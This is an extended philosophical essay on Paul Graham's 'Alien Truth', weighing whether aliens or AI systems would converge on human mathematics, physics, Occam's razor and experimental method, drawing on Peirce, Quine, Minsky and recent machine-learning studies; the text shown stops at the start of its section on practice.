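# Paul Graham's "Alien Truth" and the ideas any intelligent mind would reach

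## What does "Alien Truth" propose?

*Alien Truth* (2022) is an essay of about 650 words by Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, on what he calls alien truths. These are truths that intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, if they exist, would plausibly share with us. Mathematics and physics are the usual candidates, but Graham thinks there are more and that philosophers would do well to look for them. His proposal raises an old philosophical question about how much of what people know reflects the world and how much reflects the kind of creature they are.

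Graham is better known for business than for philosophy. He co-founded Y Combinator, which funds startups, and interviewers such as Tyler Cowen, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, ask him about founders and talent. But he majored in philosophy for most of college, was disappointed by it, and has returned to the subject in his essays.

Graham begins with two kinds of truth that he treats as settled. Mathematical truths would be the same for aliens because they are "true by definition", which presumably means that anyone who adopts the same definitions gets the same theorems. Truths of physics would also be the same, because they don't depend on who measures them. For example, a carbon atom would have the same mass on the aliens' planet as on ours.

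Graham then proposes a third class of ideas. He thinks aliens would share the principle that a controlled experiment (one that compares cases alike in everything except the factor under test) entitles us to believe a hypothesis more, in proportion to the result. He finds it "fairly likely" that practice would make them better at things. They would "probably" share Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. His only argument for these examples is that "there doesn't seem anything specifically human about any of these ideas," which depends heavily on how well a human can notice what is specifically human.

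Graham uses the imaginary alien as "a threshold, or more precisely a target, for truth". Someone looking for the most general truths short of mathematics and physics needs a way to tell which of two ideas is more general. Graham's way is to drop whatever depends on being human and see what is left. This works whether or not aliens exist. Graham concedes that we can only guess what forms intelligence might take, and he sets that question aside.

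Graham also sets a low threshold for including an idea: it need only be one that "might plausibly be relevant to aliens". His example is justice, since he would bet neither for nor against every intelligent being understanding the concept. A low threshold makes sense for a search, because a wrongly excluded idea is lost, while a wrongly included one takes only some thought to consider. But "relevant to aliens" is a much looser standard than the earlier "true for aliens too". For example, hunger might well be relevant to aliens, and so might many false beliefs about it.

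Graham calls philosophy the "obvious choice" of name for the search for alien truths, and he is fairly sure that Aristotle would have counted it as philosophy. He also considers defining philosophy as this search, meaning that it is what philosophers should be doing "whether or not they currently are", but he doesn't insist on the name. He ends by saying that the value of looking for alien truths is itself probably an alien truth.

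### From useful ideas to shared ones

Graham had tried to fix philosophy before. In *How to Do Philosophy* (2007), he argued that confusion over words drives most philosophical debates. Everyday words work well enough in ordinary use, but philosophers push them too far. Graham approved of Aristotle's aim of finding the most general truths. But Aristotle had also decided that knowledge with no practical use was nobler, so nothing warned him when he was talking nonsense. Graham proposed asking instead, "Of all the useful things we can say, which are the most general?" An idea would count as useful if people who read about it did anything differently afterward. His examples were the controlled experiment, evolution, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting.

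Graham had already written about aliens a year earlier, in *How Art Can Be Good* (2006). He pictured tastes as concentric rings, with things that appeal to you and your friends near the middle, things that appeal to most humans further out, and perhaps an outermost ring for things that appeal to "most sentient beings (whatever that means)". He wrote that space aliens probably wouldn't care for human faces but would mostly agree with us about which of two proofs was better, an idea he took from the mathematician Paul Erdős. "Alien Truth" (2022) applies these rings to the 2007 project.

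"Alien Truth" tests an idea by whether aliens would share it, while Graham's older test was whether it changes what readers do. The older test let in any influential idea, true or not. A commenter under Huenemann's blog post *Relevancy test for Philosophy* (2008) gave the example of Hitler, whose ideas changed how people acted. Another commenter there guessed that Graham had avoided the word "truth" on purpose, because something like the controlled experiment is useful without being true or false. By 2022 Graham had resolved this difficulty by rewording the example as a principle about how much belief an experiment justifies, which can be true even though a method can't.

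The new test also avoids a complaint made in *Response to PG's "How to Do Philosophy"*, a May 2009 reply by a programmer and student of philosophy. The writer asks, "Useful in terms of what?" Nobody can measure usefulness without first saying what is worth having, and that is one of the things philosophy is for. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to the new test, which never mentions use. The rest of the reply, which compares philosophy to poetry and to tuning a violin, probably wouldn't persuade Graham.

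The alien test lacks two advantages of Graham's 2007 test. Anyone could run the earlier test, at least roughly, by watching readers. It also limited vagueness, because a writer who must give definite advice can't stretch words far beyond their clear meanings. With the alien test, whether aliens would understand justice depends on what you mean by "justice", and in 2007 Graham took that kind of answer as a sign that a debate had gone wrong.

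One participant in an online forum thread, *Philosophy by Paul Graham Link*, grouped the 2007 essay with the work of the pragmatists, the American school that ties the meaning of ideas to their practical effects, and suggested asking a scholar of pragmatism whether Graham had said anything new. The comparison fits, since Charles Sanders Peirce's *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) contains a forerunner of each of Graham's tests. Peirce held that two ideas differ in meaning only if they could make some difference in practice. Later in the paper, he defined truth as the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end. He added that if humanity died out and another race arose that was able and inclined to investigate, it would reach the same opinion. Graham doesn't mention Peirce in either essay.

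### The same fact, the same concept, the same belief

Graham's talk of "sharing" a truth covers different things, as the mass of a carbon atom shows. The mass is the same on any planet, so the fact holds even for aliens who know no chemistry. But aliens might not have the concept of a carbon atom. A concept is a summary that keeps some information about things and drops the rest, as "tree" keeps the trunk and the leaves and drops the number of twigs. Aliens might sort matter by summaries quite unlike our chemical elements. Even aliens who had the concept could be wrong about the mass.

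In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished facts from the concepts people use to understand them. He wrote that a Martian scientist with no understanding of vision could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon but would never grasp the human concept of lightning, which depends on how lightning looks to us. He also argued that there can be facts no one has the concepts to express. For example, there would have been transfinite numbers (infinite numbers of different sizes) even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them. Nagel thought humans might never be able to form the concepts needed to express some facts. If he is right, Graham's search can find only the general truths that humans can formulate, and there may be others.

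Graham's wording shifts among fact, belief and concept. He writes that "it would be true for aliens" that one improves by practicing, which is a fact about aliens that they might never have noticed. He says we would "share" Occam's razor with them, so presumably they accept it or at least reason by it. For justice, he considers whether they would "understand the concept".

The opening of "Alien Truth" establishes less than it seems to. A fact such as the mass of a carbon atom can be the same everywhere whether or not any mind knows it. Aliens would share our concepts or beliefs only if minds or learning systems with different origins converged on them, and the carbon atom's mass is not evidence that they do.

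The claims that practice improves skill and that sleep helps learning both pass the 2007 test, because they change what people do. They lead people to practice scales, for example, or to go to bed before an exam. Only the first seems to pass the alien test. Practice requires a being that does some things badly, tries again and changes through trying, and it is hard to see why only humans would be like that. Sleep requires a body that shuts down at intervals, which an intelligent being might not have.

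So the claim about sleep fails, but imagining the alien leads to a more general one. Suppose sleep helps people because it gives them time to sort through earlier experience while nothing new comes in. Then learners in general may gain from going back over what they have already taken in, even if they never sleep. That claim would still need to be checked. Graham recommended a similar move from the specific to the general in 2007, when he told would-be philosophers to start with "Joe's has good burritos" and work up to what makes anything good.

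### Can a shared belief be false?

A false belief can qualify, and the best example is about four hundred years old. The astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote the *Somnium*, a story about a voyage to the moon that grew out of his student dissertation on how the heavens would look from there. His son published it in 1634. People on Earth do not feel the Earth's motion, and Kepler reasoned that someone standing on the moon would be just as unaware of the moon's, as Christianson recounts in *Kepler's Somnium* (1976). In the story, the moon is called Levania and seems "no less motionless to its inhabitants than our Earth to us", as quoted in The Last Word on Nothing's *Kepler on the Moon, Part 2* (2014). Observers on any smoothly moving world would be inclined to think that their world stands still. This belief is false, but it qualifies by the only argument Graham gives for his third class, because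 nothing about it is specifically human.

Evolution might supply more cases. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains that well-designed defenses give many false alarms because a false alarm does little harm, while a missed danger may be fatal. Let *p* be the probability that a rustle in the grass is a predator, *M* the loss from staying put when it is one, and *F* the loss from running when it isn't. An animal should run whenever *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, whenever *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, the animal should run at any risk above 1 in 101, even though most of its alarms will be false. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (2018) applies this reasoning to the human habit of seeing purposes and intentions where there are none. Aliens whose ancestors had enemies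 might have the same habit, and might share the mistaken belief of many humans that storms are angry.

That argument is weaker than it looks. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (2017) points out that the best response depends on how common the danger is, as well as on how much harm each kind of error does. Where predators are rare enough, *p* stays below the threshold and the animal does best to ignore the rustle. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020) also distinguishes how an animal acts from what it believes. An animal that runs at a 2 percent risk may be estimating the risk at exactly 2 percent, in which case it holds no false belief even if there was no predator. So the smoke detector argument gives us reason to expect jumpy aliens, but much less reason to expect deluded ones. Kepler's case doesn't have this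 weakness, because the misleading evidence there comes from the observer's situation.

For Peirce, the truth is what investigators would agree on if they carried the investigation far enough. Moon-dwellers who did enough astronomy would stop believing that their moon was motionless, as humans stopped believing that Earth was. Graham doesn't include this condition in his alien test. Adding it would make it valid to infer that a shared belief is true, but it would also make the test impossible to apply with any certainty today, because nobody knows which present beliefs will survive. Peirce himself allowed that human perversity might keep an arbitrary proposition universally accepted for as long as the human race lasts.

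A claim that fails the test can still be true, so "aliens wouldn't share that" doesn't refute it. Sleep helps human learners whether or not it would help aliens, and most of medicine, law and history is similarly specific to humans. This isn't an objection to Graham, because he is looking only for the most general truths.

The harder problem is that there are no aliens to ask, so anyone who applies the test has to imagine one. Nagel warned that our imagination is limited because it draws on our own experience. People who invent animals for a distant planet tend to give them eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when told to let their imagination run wild. When Graham finds nothing specifically human in Occam's razor, he may be right, or he may be missing something because he is human himself.

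Graham's likely answer is that alien truth is a "heuristic", a rule of thumb for finding ideas, and he says that "we can only guess". He predicts that the best guesses will prove "surprisingly close to optimal", but gives no reason and acknowledges that this prediction is itself a guess yet to be tested. The heuristic answer is fair against the shared-error objection, because a search method can produce false candidates as long as something else weeds them out, although Graham doesn't say what would. It is weaker against the problem of imagination, because the errors in our guesses all lean toward the human and so wouldn't tend to cancel out as random errors would.

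### What Graham says about AI

Graham suggests that AIs could give us evidence about these truths, where we otherwise have to rely on imagination. He writes that we may one day have "something like alien life among us in the form ...", and that this might let us be precise about which truths an intelligent being would *have* to share with us. For example, it might be impossible to build something "we'd consider intelligent" that doesn't use Occam's razor, and someone might eventually prove this. Graham published the essay in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he thanks Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, for reading a draft.

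Graham says such research would be very interesting, but that it is unnecessary for his purposes and not "even the same field". It would locate the exact line between what every intelligent being must hold and what it may do without. Philosophy as he conceives it aims at alien truth and sees what ideas result. The two inquiries might meet one day, from quite different directions. Until they do, he thinks it would be "too constraining" to consider only ideas that are certain to be alien truths.

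The phrase "we'd consider intelligent" could make Graham's example circular. If people don't call a machine intelligent when it ignores simplicity, then every intelligent machine will use Occam's razor by definition, and the discovery will be about how people use a word. A proof of the kind Graham imagines would need to define intelligence without mentioning the razor, such as by success at some range of tasks, and then show that nothing can succeed at those tasks without it.

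## Would aliens share our mathematics and physics?

Graham gives mathematics and physics one sentence each. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had already made a much fuller argument in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that humans and aliens could converse if both wanted to, because they would think in similar ways. He gave two reasons, which he called economics and sparseness.

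The economics argument is that every mind has limited space, time and materials, and so needs efficient ways to represent objects, causes and goals. If a scene has 50 features, they form about a quadrillion different subsets. A mind that treated every subset as a new situation would never see the same thing twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. Grouping features into objects solves this, and Minsky saw no other solution that would evolve as easily.

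Minsky's more unusual claim, the sparseness principle, is that if two simple processes produce similar results, the results are usually identical. His evidence came from Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols one at a time according to a finite table of rules. Because each table is finite, the machines can be listed starting with the smallest tables, and Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the first few thousand. Some machines stopped, many just erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any other way of counting must be so much more complicated that any mind would find ordinary counting first.

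He also tried to show how hard it is to alter arithmetic slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from each would make 0 equal 6. 4 + 5 is 9, which is also 3 + 6, so it would equal 3, and a sum could be smaller than either of the numbers added. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, and a clock face is one, with 12 in place of 6. But a shepherd who counted this way couldn't tell six sheep from none. Minsky explains this by arguing that there are very few small sets of rules, and each has a vast number of consequences. If you change one consequence, probably no small set of rules yields the altered version.

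As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days trying to invent an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, and he came to believe that none exists. One does exist if numbers don't have to lie on a line. Its three signs are directions 120 degrees apart, and equal amounts of all three cancel out. But this arithmetic is the complex numbers, which mathematicians already had, so the exception is fairly good evidence for his principle.

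Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", and the Turing machine search is biased toward counting, because a Turing machine handles separate symbols in separate steps. A catalog of continuous processes, like currents in a fluid, might have begun with something else. Minsky suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were isolated in the same way as arithmetic, but had no similar search to support this. He also conceded that his reasoning might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. The concerns of far more advanced aliens might be unintelligible to us.

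### Does "true by definition" settle it?

Graham, who doesn't rely on anything like sparseness, says aliens would share our mathematics because it is true by definition. The philosopher W. V. Quine had attacked this view of mathematics in *Truth by Convention* (1936). A definition, strictly speaking, is an abbreviation. If "kilometer" is short for "a thousand meters", we can say that a mountain over five thousand meters high is over five kilometers high, but the definition didn't make the mountain that high. Definitions only let us restate truths, so a theorem can be true by definition only if it abbreviates something that was already true.

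Aliens would probably agree that if our axioms hold, then so do our theorems, but this guarantees very little. Quine pointed out that sociology and Greek mythology can also be put in if-then form. Aliens could agree that some statements about Zeus follow from others without sharing our mythology. To share our geometry in any stronger sense, they would have to find our axioms worth adopting.

Another reply is that we stipulate the axioms as true. Quine showed that we could do this for physics too, by stipulating general principles about the words "later than", then about "mass" or "energy", and revising them whenever observations made that convenient. So stipulation can't explain why mathematics is a special case. It also can't be the source of logic. There are infinitely many logical truths, so the stipulations have to be general, such as "every statement of this form is true". To apply that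 to a particular statement, we must infer that the statement is true because it has this form, and that inference already uses logic.

Quine allowed that people might follow conventions in practice before putting them into words, but he doubted that calling this "convention" would explain anything. He did accept that people hold on to logic and mathematics more firmly than to anything else and would give them up last, if at all. But that describes human behavior and doesn't settle whether aliens would hold on to the same statements, which Graham's phrase was supposed to do.

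### Which axioms would they choose?

Even human mathematicians might have chosen different axioms. *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (Hamkins, 2024) describes a hypothetical history in which they adopted the continuum hypothesis as one. The whole numbers form the smallest kind of infinite set, and the real numbers (all the points on a line) form a larger one. The hypothesis is that there is no size in between. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, can neither prove nor refute it if they are consistent, and mathematicians today don't generally treat it as an axiom.

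In Hamkins's alternative history, Newton and Leibniz are a little clearer about infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities of early calculus. The philosopher George Berkeley mocked them as "the ghosts of departed quantities", since they seemed to be neither zero nor anything else. The imaginary Newton and Leibniz answer that infinitesimals belong to a second, larger realm of numbers. This realm obeys the same laws as the ordinary one and fills every gap, so that, for example, a number lies between 0 and all the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that this idea is sound, but in the imaginary history it is the basis of calculus from the start.

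Around 1900, mathematicians were looking for a description of each of their number systems that fit no other. Those in the imaginary history would have wanted one for the larger system with infinitesimals too. If the continuum hypothesis is true, such a description exists, because exactly one number system of the smallest possible size obeys the algebraic laws of the real numbers and fills every gap that a pair of ordinary infinite lists can mark out. If the hypothesis is false, several different systems fit that description. So mathematicians who felt that calculus depended on a single system of infinitesimals would probably have adopted the continuum hypothesis as an axiom, and would have found mathematical worlds where it fails bizarre.

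Hamkins himself points out that a 1977 result by Jean Esterle picks out a single system without the continuum hypothesis, by describing it as the one that fits inside all the others. The imaginary mathematicians might have switched to that description. Hamkins answers that other natural candidates would remain, and that the continuum hypothesis makes them all coincide. This is reasonable, but it makes the axiom look more like a great convenience than a necessity.

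Mathematicians in the two histories would do the same sums, get the same results in calculus, and agree about what follows from ZFC with the continuum hypothesis and what follows without it. They would disagree about which assumptions about infinite sets are basic, a question far removed from counting. Minsky expected something like this, since he thought sparseness must fail once ideas are complicated enough to have many variants. Hamkins takes his story to support pluralism, the view that mathematics has more than one legitimate foundation. Someone who thinks there is a single true universe of sets could instead take it as an argument that the continuum hypothesis is true.

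Aliens might also share a theorem without sharing our reasons for it. Hamkins discusses the "mathoids" imagined by the philosopher Sharon Berry, creatures who find Fermat's Last Theorem immediately obvious and feel no need to prove it. They would agree with a human number theorist that the theorem is true, but would have little to say about why.

### Would they like the same proofs?

Graham makes a bolder claim about mathematics when he compares alien truth to an idea from Paul Erdős, who was also the source of Graham's 2006 remark about aliens and proofs. Erdős used to say that an especially good proof was in God's book. Graham takes this to mean that such a proof is more discovered than invented, and that everyone would recognize its goodness. He adds that if there are alien truths, "there's more in God's book than math".

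Sparseness gives some support to the part about discovery. If a theorem has only a few very short proofs, mathematicians who look for short proofs will tend to find the same ones, wherever they live. But the length of a proof depends on what mathematicians are allowed to assume. In Hamkins's imaginary history, mathematicians eventually discover the definitions of limits that our students learn, but consider them complicated and unnecessary because infinitesimals are more direct. The logician Kurt Gödel, whom Hamkins quotes, also thought infinitesimals simplified proofs, and predicted that they would be part of the analysis of the future. So the two histories could have different books for calculus, even though every proof in either book would be valid in both histories. The mathoids' book would presumably contain no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

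Mathematicians can now compare an AI's proofs with their own, but if they admire the AI's proofs, that is weak evidence that they would also admire an alien's. An AI that learned mathematics from human proofs has probably picked up some human taste.

### Physics for a different kind of inquirer

The usual argument for shared physics, which the astronomer Carl Sagan helped make popular, is that aliens live in the same universe as us and so must find the same laws. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher objects that what inquirers find depends on their bodies, senses and societies as well as on nature. He compares the science of remote aliens to human science in the remote future, which we also couldn't hope to understand now.

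The physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner discuss this question in their 2025 book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?*. In an extract, *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?*, they ask how we know that technologically advanced aliens would want to understand the universe at all. In *Do aliens do physics?* (2026), Whiteson suggests that aliens might develop technology without any theory behind it.

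Humans have also succeeded without theory, as when they bred animals long before there was a science of genetics. But Minsky's paper contains a partial answer, which is that theory saves time. He estimated that evolution took a trillion bird-years to "discover" flight, while people needed only hundreds of person-years. Extremely patient aliens could perhaps reach the stars by trial and error, but those in a hurry would have a strong reason to work out some theory, though not necessarily ours.

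Aliens might not even need numbers. Counting requires things that stay distinct long enough to be counted, and intelligent beings who lived in a fluid, among currents that merge and divide, might rarely meet any. Minsky has a better answer here than he does about technology. His machines counted their own symbols, so a mind that can tell its thoughts apart has something to count even if nothing around it stays distinct. But it might still never use numbers to describe the world. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), the philosopher Hartry Field showed that Newton's theory of gravitation doesn't strictly need them by restating it using relations among points of space and time, such as one point lying between two others.

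These objections put in doubt whether aliens would have our concepts and, in the case of technology without theory, whether they would have general beliefs about physics at all. None of them affects the facts, such as the mass of a carbon atom. Field's version of gravitation, for example, describes the same falling apples as Newton's.

The whole debate is weak because it has only one example to go on. IAI's *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* asks what could justify extrapolating from human science alone, and the question applies equally to people who conclude that alien science would differ from ours.

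### What neural networks make of physics

Neural networks offer a second example of a sort, because researchers can train them on physical data and then examine what they have learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million sequences, each representing a different solar system. It became extremely good at predicting where planets would go next, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions fit the data, and 1 is perfect.)

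The researchers then checked whether the network had learned the law of gravity. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law every time. So a learner can predict orbits almost perfectly without anything like our concept of gravitational force.

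This failure depended on details of the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and that the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu's group gave their networks continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Then they varied how many past positions the network was given.

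With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The 100-position network resembled Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and the two-position network resembled Newton, who explained them by forces acting from moment to moment. The Kepler-like network also made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

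This is the nearest thing to an experiment on Rescher's claim. The planets and the network's basic design stayed the same, and changing only its memory changed which quantities it represented best. The difference is still mild, because Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's laws. Both networks represented something true, and each partly encoded what the other encoded well. The researchers also had to know about forces and ellipses to look for them, so their method would have missed a concept that no physicist has thought of.

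Kepler's laws describe the motion of planets, but Newton's also cover cannonballs and tides. A mind that had to deal with all of these might therefore arrive at Newton's laws or something equally general. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* They trained 1,000 copies of a network that could assemble a theory of motion from 172 possible mathematical terms. The copies differed only in their random starting points. Each began with a mass on a spring, then moved on to a pendulum, gravity and harder problems, and had to use one theory for all of them.

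As the networks were given more problems, their theories got simpler. In one network, the number of terms that mattered for the spring fell from 20 to 6. The networks also moved together from one textbook formulation of mechanics to another. On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90 percent of them learned something like a Hamiltonian, which adds kinetic and potential energy. On the harder problems, they shifted toward a Lagrangian, which at everyday speeds subtracts potential energy from kinetic.

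Fu and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, but their evidence for convergence is weaker than that suggests. They described the motions by position and velocity, and they acknowledge that an accurate Hamiltonian theory was impossible in those coordinates for the harder problems. Their choice of coordinates therefore explains some of the convergence. They also compared 50 networks on each of the simpler problems and found that the networks' internal activity was strongly correlated. But the pattern they compared was mostly the correct acceleration, which any network that gets the right answer has to produce. All of the networks also had the same design, data and human-made menu of terms, so they were less independent of one another than aliens would be of us.

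## Which of Graham's other examples would hold for any mind?

The networks that Fu and colleagues trained moved to simpler theories as they faced more problems, which fits Graham's guess that aliens would probably share Occam's razor. His other examples were the controlled experiment, practice and justice. Each holds only for certain kinds of minds or in certain kinds of worlds, and the conditions are quite different for each.

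### Occam's razor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of complexity, gave Occam's razor an exact form in 1964. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that predicts observations and gave it a weight of 2⁻ᴸ before looking at any evidence, where *L* is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 over a 20-bit one, and the odds don't change if both fit the evidence equally well.

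Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents a theorem that seems to give any mind a reason for this. Suppose a mind predicts by averaging all its hypotheses' predictions according to their weights, and its loss is one bit for each halving of the probability it gave to what happened. If a hypothesis has weight *w*, the average gives the data at least *w* times the probability that this hypothesis gave them. So the mind's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most −log₂ *w* bits, which is *L* bits under Solomonoff's weights. If the true hypothesis is simple, *L* is small, so a mind that doesn't know it at the start has very little extra loss.

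But the theorem holds for any weights, as long as every hypothesis gets some. Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee comes from including every hypothesis, and that it isn't clear what simplicity adds. Such a mind still can't avoid a weak form of the razor. Its weights can't add up to more than 1, and only finitely many hypotheses are shorter than any given length, so it must eventually give very little weight to every long hypothesis. It could still prefer a particular 20-bit hypothesis to a particular 10-bit one.

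Lengths also depend on the language. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another with a translator, so a hypothesis's shortest lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of the translator. That constant can be large. If translation takes 100 bits in each direction, humans and aliens are certain to agree about which of two hypotheses is shorter only if the hypotheses differ by more than 200 bits. Minsky's sparseness principle gives some hope that the simplest ideas are short in most languages anyway, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

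We can also turn any set of probabilities into description lengths, with short descriptions for whatever the mind considers likely. So we could describe a mind with almost any prejudices as preferring what is simple in its own language. Unless aliens' languages resemble ours, we learn very little about what they believe from knowing that they use Occam's razor.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that whether the razor works also depends on the world. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no for each of 128 cases, and a learner has seen the answers for 64 of them. For every possible rule that fits those answers and gives yes for the next case, there is another that fits them and gives no. If all possible rules are equally likely, no method of prediction does better than guessing on average. The razor helps only where there are regularities, and only if the learner's language can describe them briefly.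 Graham could fairly reply that intelligence would be unlikely to evolve in a world without regularities, since nothing learned there would be useful. So aliens probably live in a world where some kind of razor works.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied neural networks on this same 128-case problem in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They set a network's internal weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule the untrained network followed each time. The probability of getting a particular rule fell roughly exponentially as the rule's complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's scheme. This bias toward simple rules was strong enough to cancel the exponential growth in the number of possible rules as complexity rises.

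Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. Both networks could fit the 64 training cases perfectly, but the one with the weaker bias did much worse on the other 64 when the true rule was simple. A learner with no bias did no better than chance. On very complicated rules, all three did badly. The final version of the paper was published in 2025.

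This is decent evidence for Graham's suggestion that anything intelligent would need the razor, because the learner without it learned nothing beyond the cases it had seen, but humans designed all the networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) mentions an argument that the bias comes from a standard component of these networks and suits images better than tables of data. The paper also notes that classical learning theory can prove that simplicity helps prediction when "simplicity" describes a whole class of models, but that the newer accounts apply the word to individual models and have no such proof. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects ordinary networks to Solomonoff's idea by showing that keeping their weights small already acts as a strong preference for short programs. That explains where a network's razor might come from, but not why it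 should work.

Aliens would need some prior preference among hypotheses, and in a world with regularities it would probably favor some kind of simplicity. They would tend to agree with us when one hypothesis is vastly simpler than another, but they might well choose differently between two fairly simple ones.

No mind could follow Solomonoff's method in full, because no computer can carry it out. For any predictor a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence follows a definite rule, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Every actual mind therefore misses some patterns, and the ones an alien misses may differ from the ones we miss.

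### The controlled experiment

Suppose you think there is an even chance that a fertilizer works. If it does, the treated plants will outgrow the others with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't, they will do so by luck with probability 0.2. The treated plants grow taller. By Bayes' rule, your belief should rise to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose you put the treated plants on the sunny side of the garden. They would probably have grown taller anyway, so the chance of seeing this result if the hypothesis is false rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the result raises your belief only to about 0.57. Controls matter because they make the result unlikely if the hypothesis is false.

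Any being that has degrees of belief and follows the rules of probability must agree with this arithmetic, so Graham's principle is close to a mathematical truth. Aliens could still disagree about the 0.2, since that number depends on which other causes they take seriously. Choosing the treated plants by coin toss helps even with causes nobody has thought of.

It is less obvious that aliens would need experiments, since they might get by on careful observation or instinct. A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* makes this harder to believe. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that keeps making good decisions without retraining, across a large range of interventions in its environment, must have learned an approximately correct causal model of whatever bears on its success. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had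 some treatment. To judge their risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

The proof treats the agent as an oracle. Someone can vary the mixture of interventions and work out the causal links from the exact points where the agent's choice changes. The recovered model is exact if the agent's decisions are perfect, and its error grows in proportion to any small shortfall in them.

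This supports experiments because observation alone usually can't show which of two things causes the other. When two quantities rise and fall together, the records are generally consistent with either one causing the other. To tell which, a learner needs interventions or extra assumptions. So robust aliens must have intervened in their world, inherited or borrowed the results of interventions, or started with assumptions that happened to be right, and only the first of these looks much like science.

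The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and its own decisions must not affect the environment in ways that matter to its success. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with agents that do change their surroundings. They assumed a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and with fixed probabilities of moving between them. They showed that an agent's choices reveal those probabilities if it can achieve goals made up of many steps. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, *n* the number of steps in the longest goals and δ the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

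√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of one half, a perfect agent with 51-step goals must encode the probability to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must encode it that accurately once its goals reach 101 steps.

In the proof, the agent faces choices between two incompatible goals. In Nayebi's version (*What Capable Agents Must Know*, 2026), the agent must commit in advance to one of two outcomes, either that an action will have a certain effect at most, say, 30 times in 100 attempts, or that it will have that effect more often. A capable agent picks whichever is more likely. If we raise or lower the 30 until the agent's choice changes, we learn roughly what probability it is acting on.

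Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an important exception. It needs no such model, since it can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also caution that where their theorem does apply, it shows only that the information is in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Later work relaxed several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can see only in part. But it also gives a case where the model is unnecessary. If every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the true probabilities. Nayebi assumed only good average performance, and showed that two nearly perfect agents that keep no unnecessary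 distinctions must divide up situations in the same way, though each may encode them differently. This is a form of convergence, but only for agents facing the same tasks, because an agent doesn't have to notice a difference that its tasks never test.

These theorems have the form that Graham's imagined proof would need, but they show only that a model is necessary, not that it must be simple. An agent could store a perfectly accurate model as an enormous table, without using Occam's razor. The no-free-lunch theorems supply part of the missing argument, because a mind that has seen only some of its world can't fill in the rest of the table without favoring some possibilities over others. Together, the results imply that a capable mind with limited experience needs a bias that suits its world, but nobody has shown that this bias must be the same as ours.

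### Practice

If Graham means that some minds improve by practicing, humans already prove it. If he means that every mind must, it is probably false.

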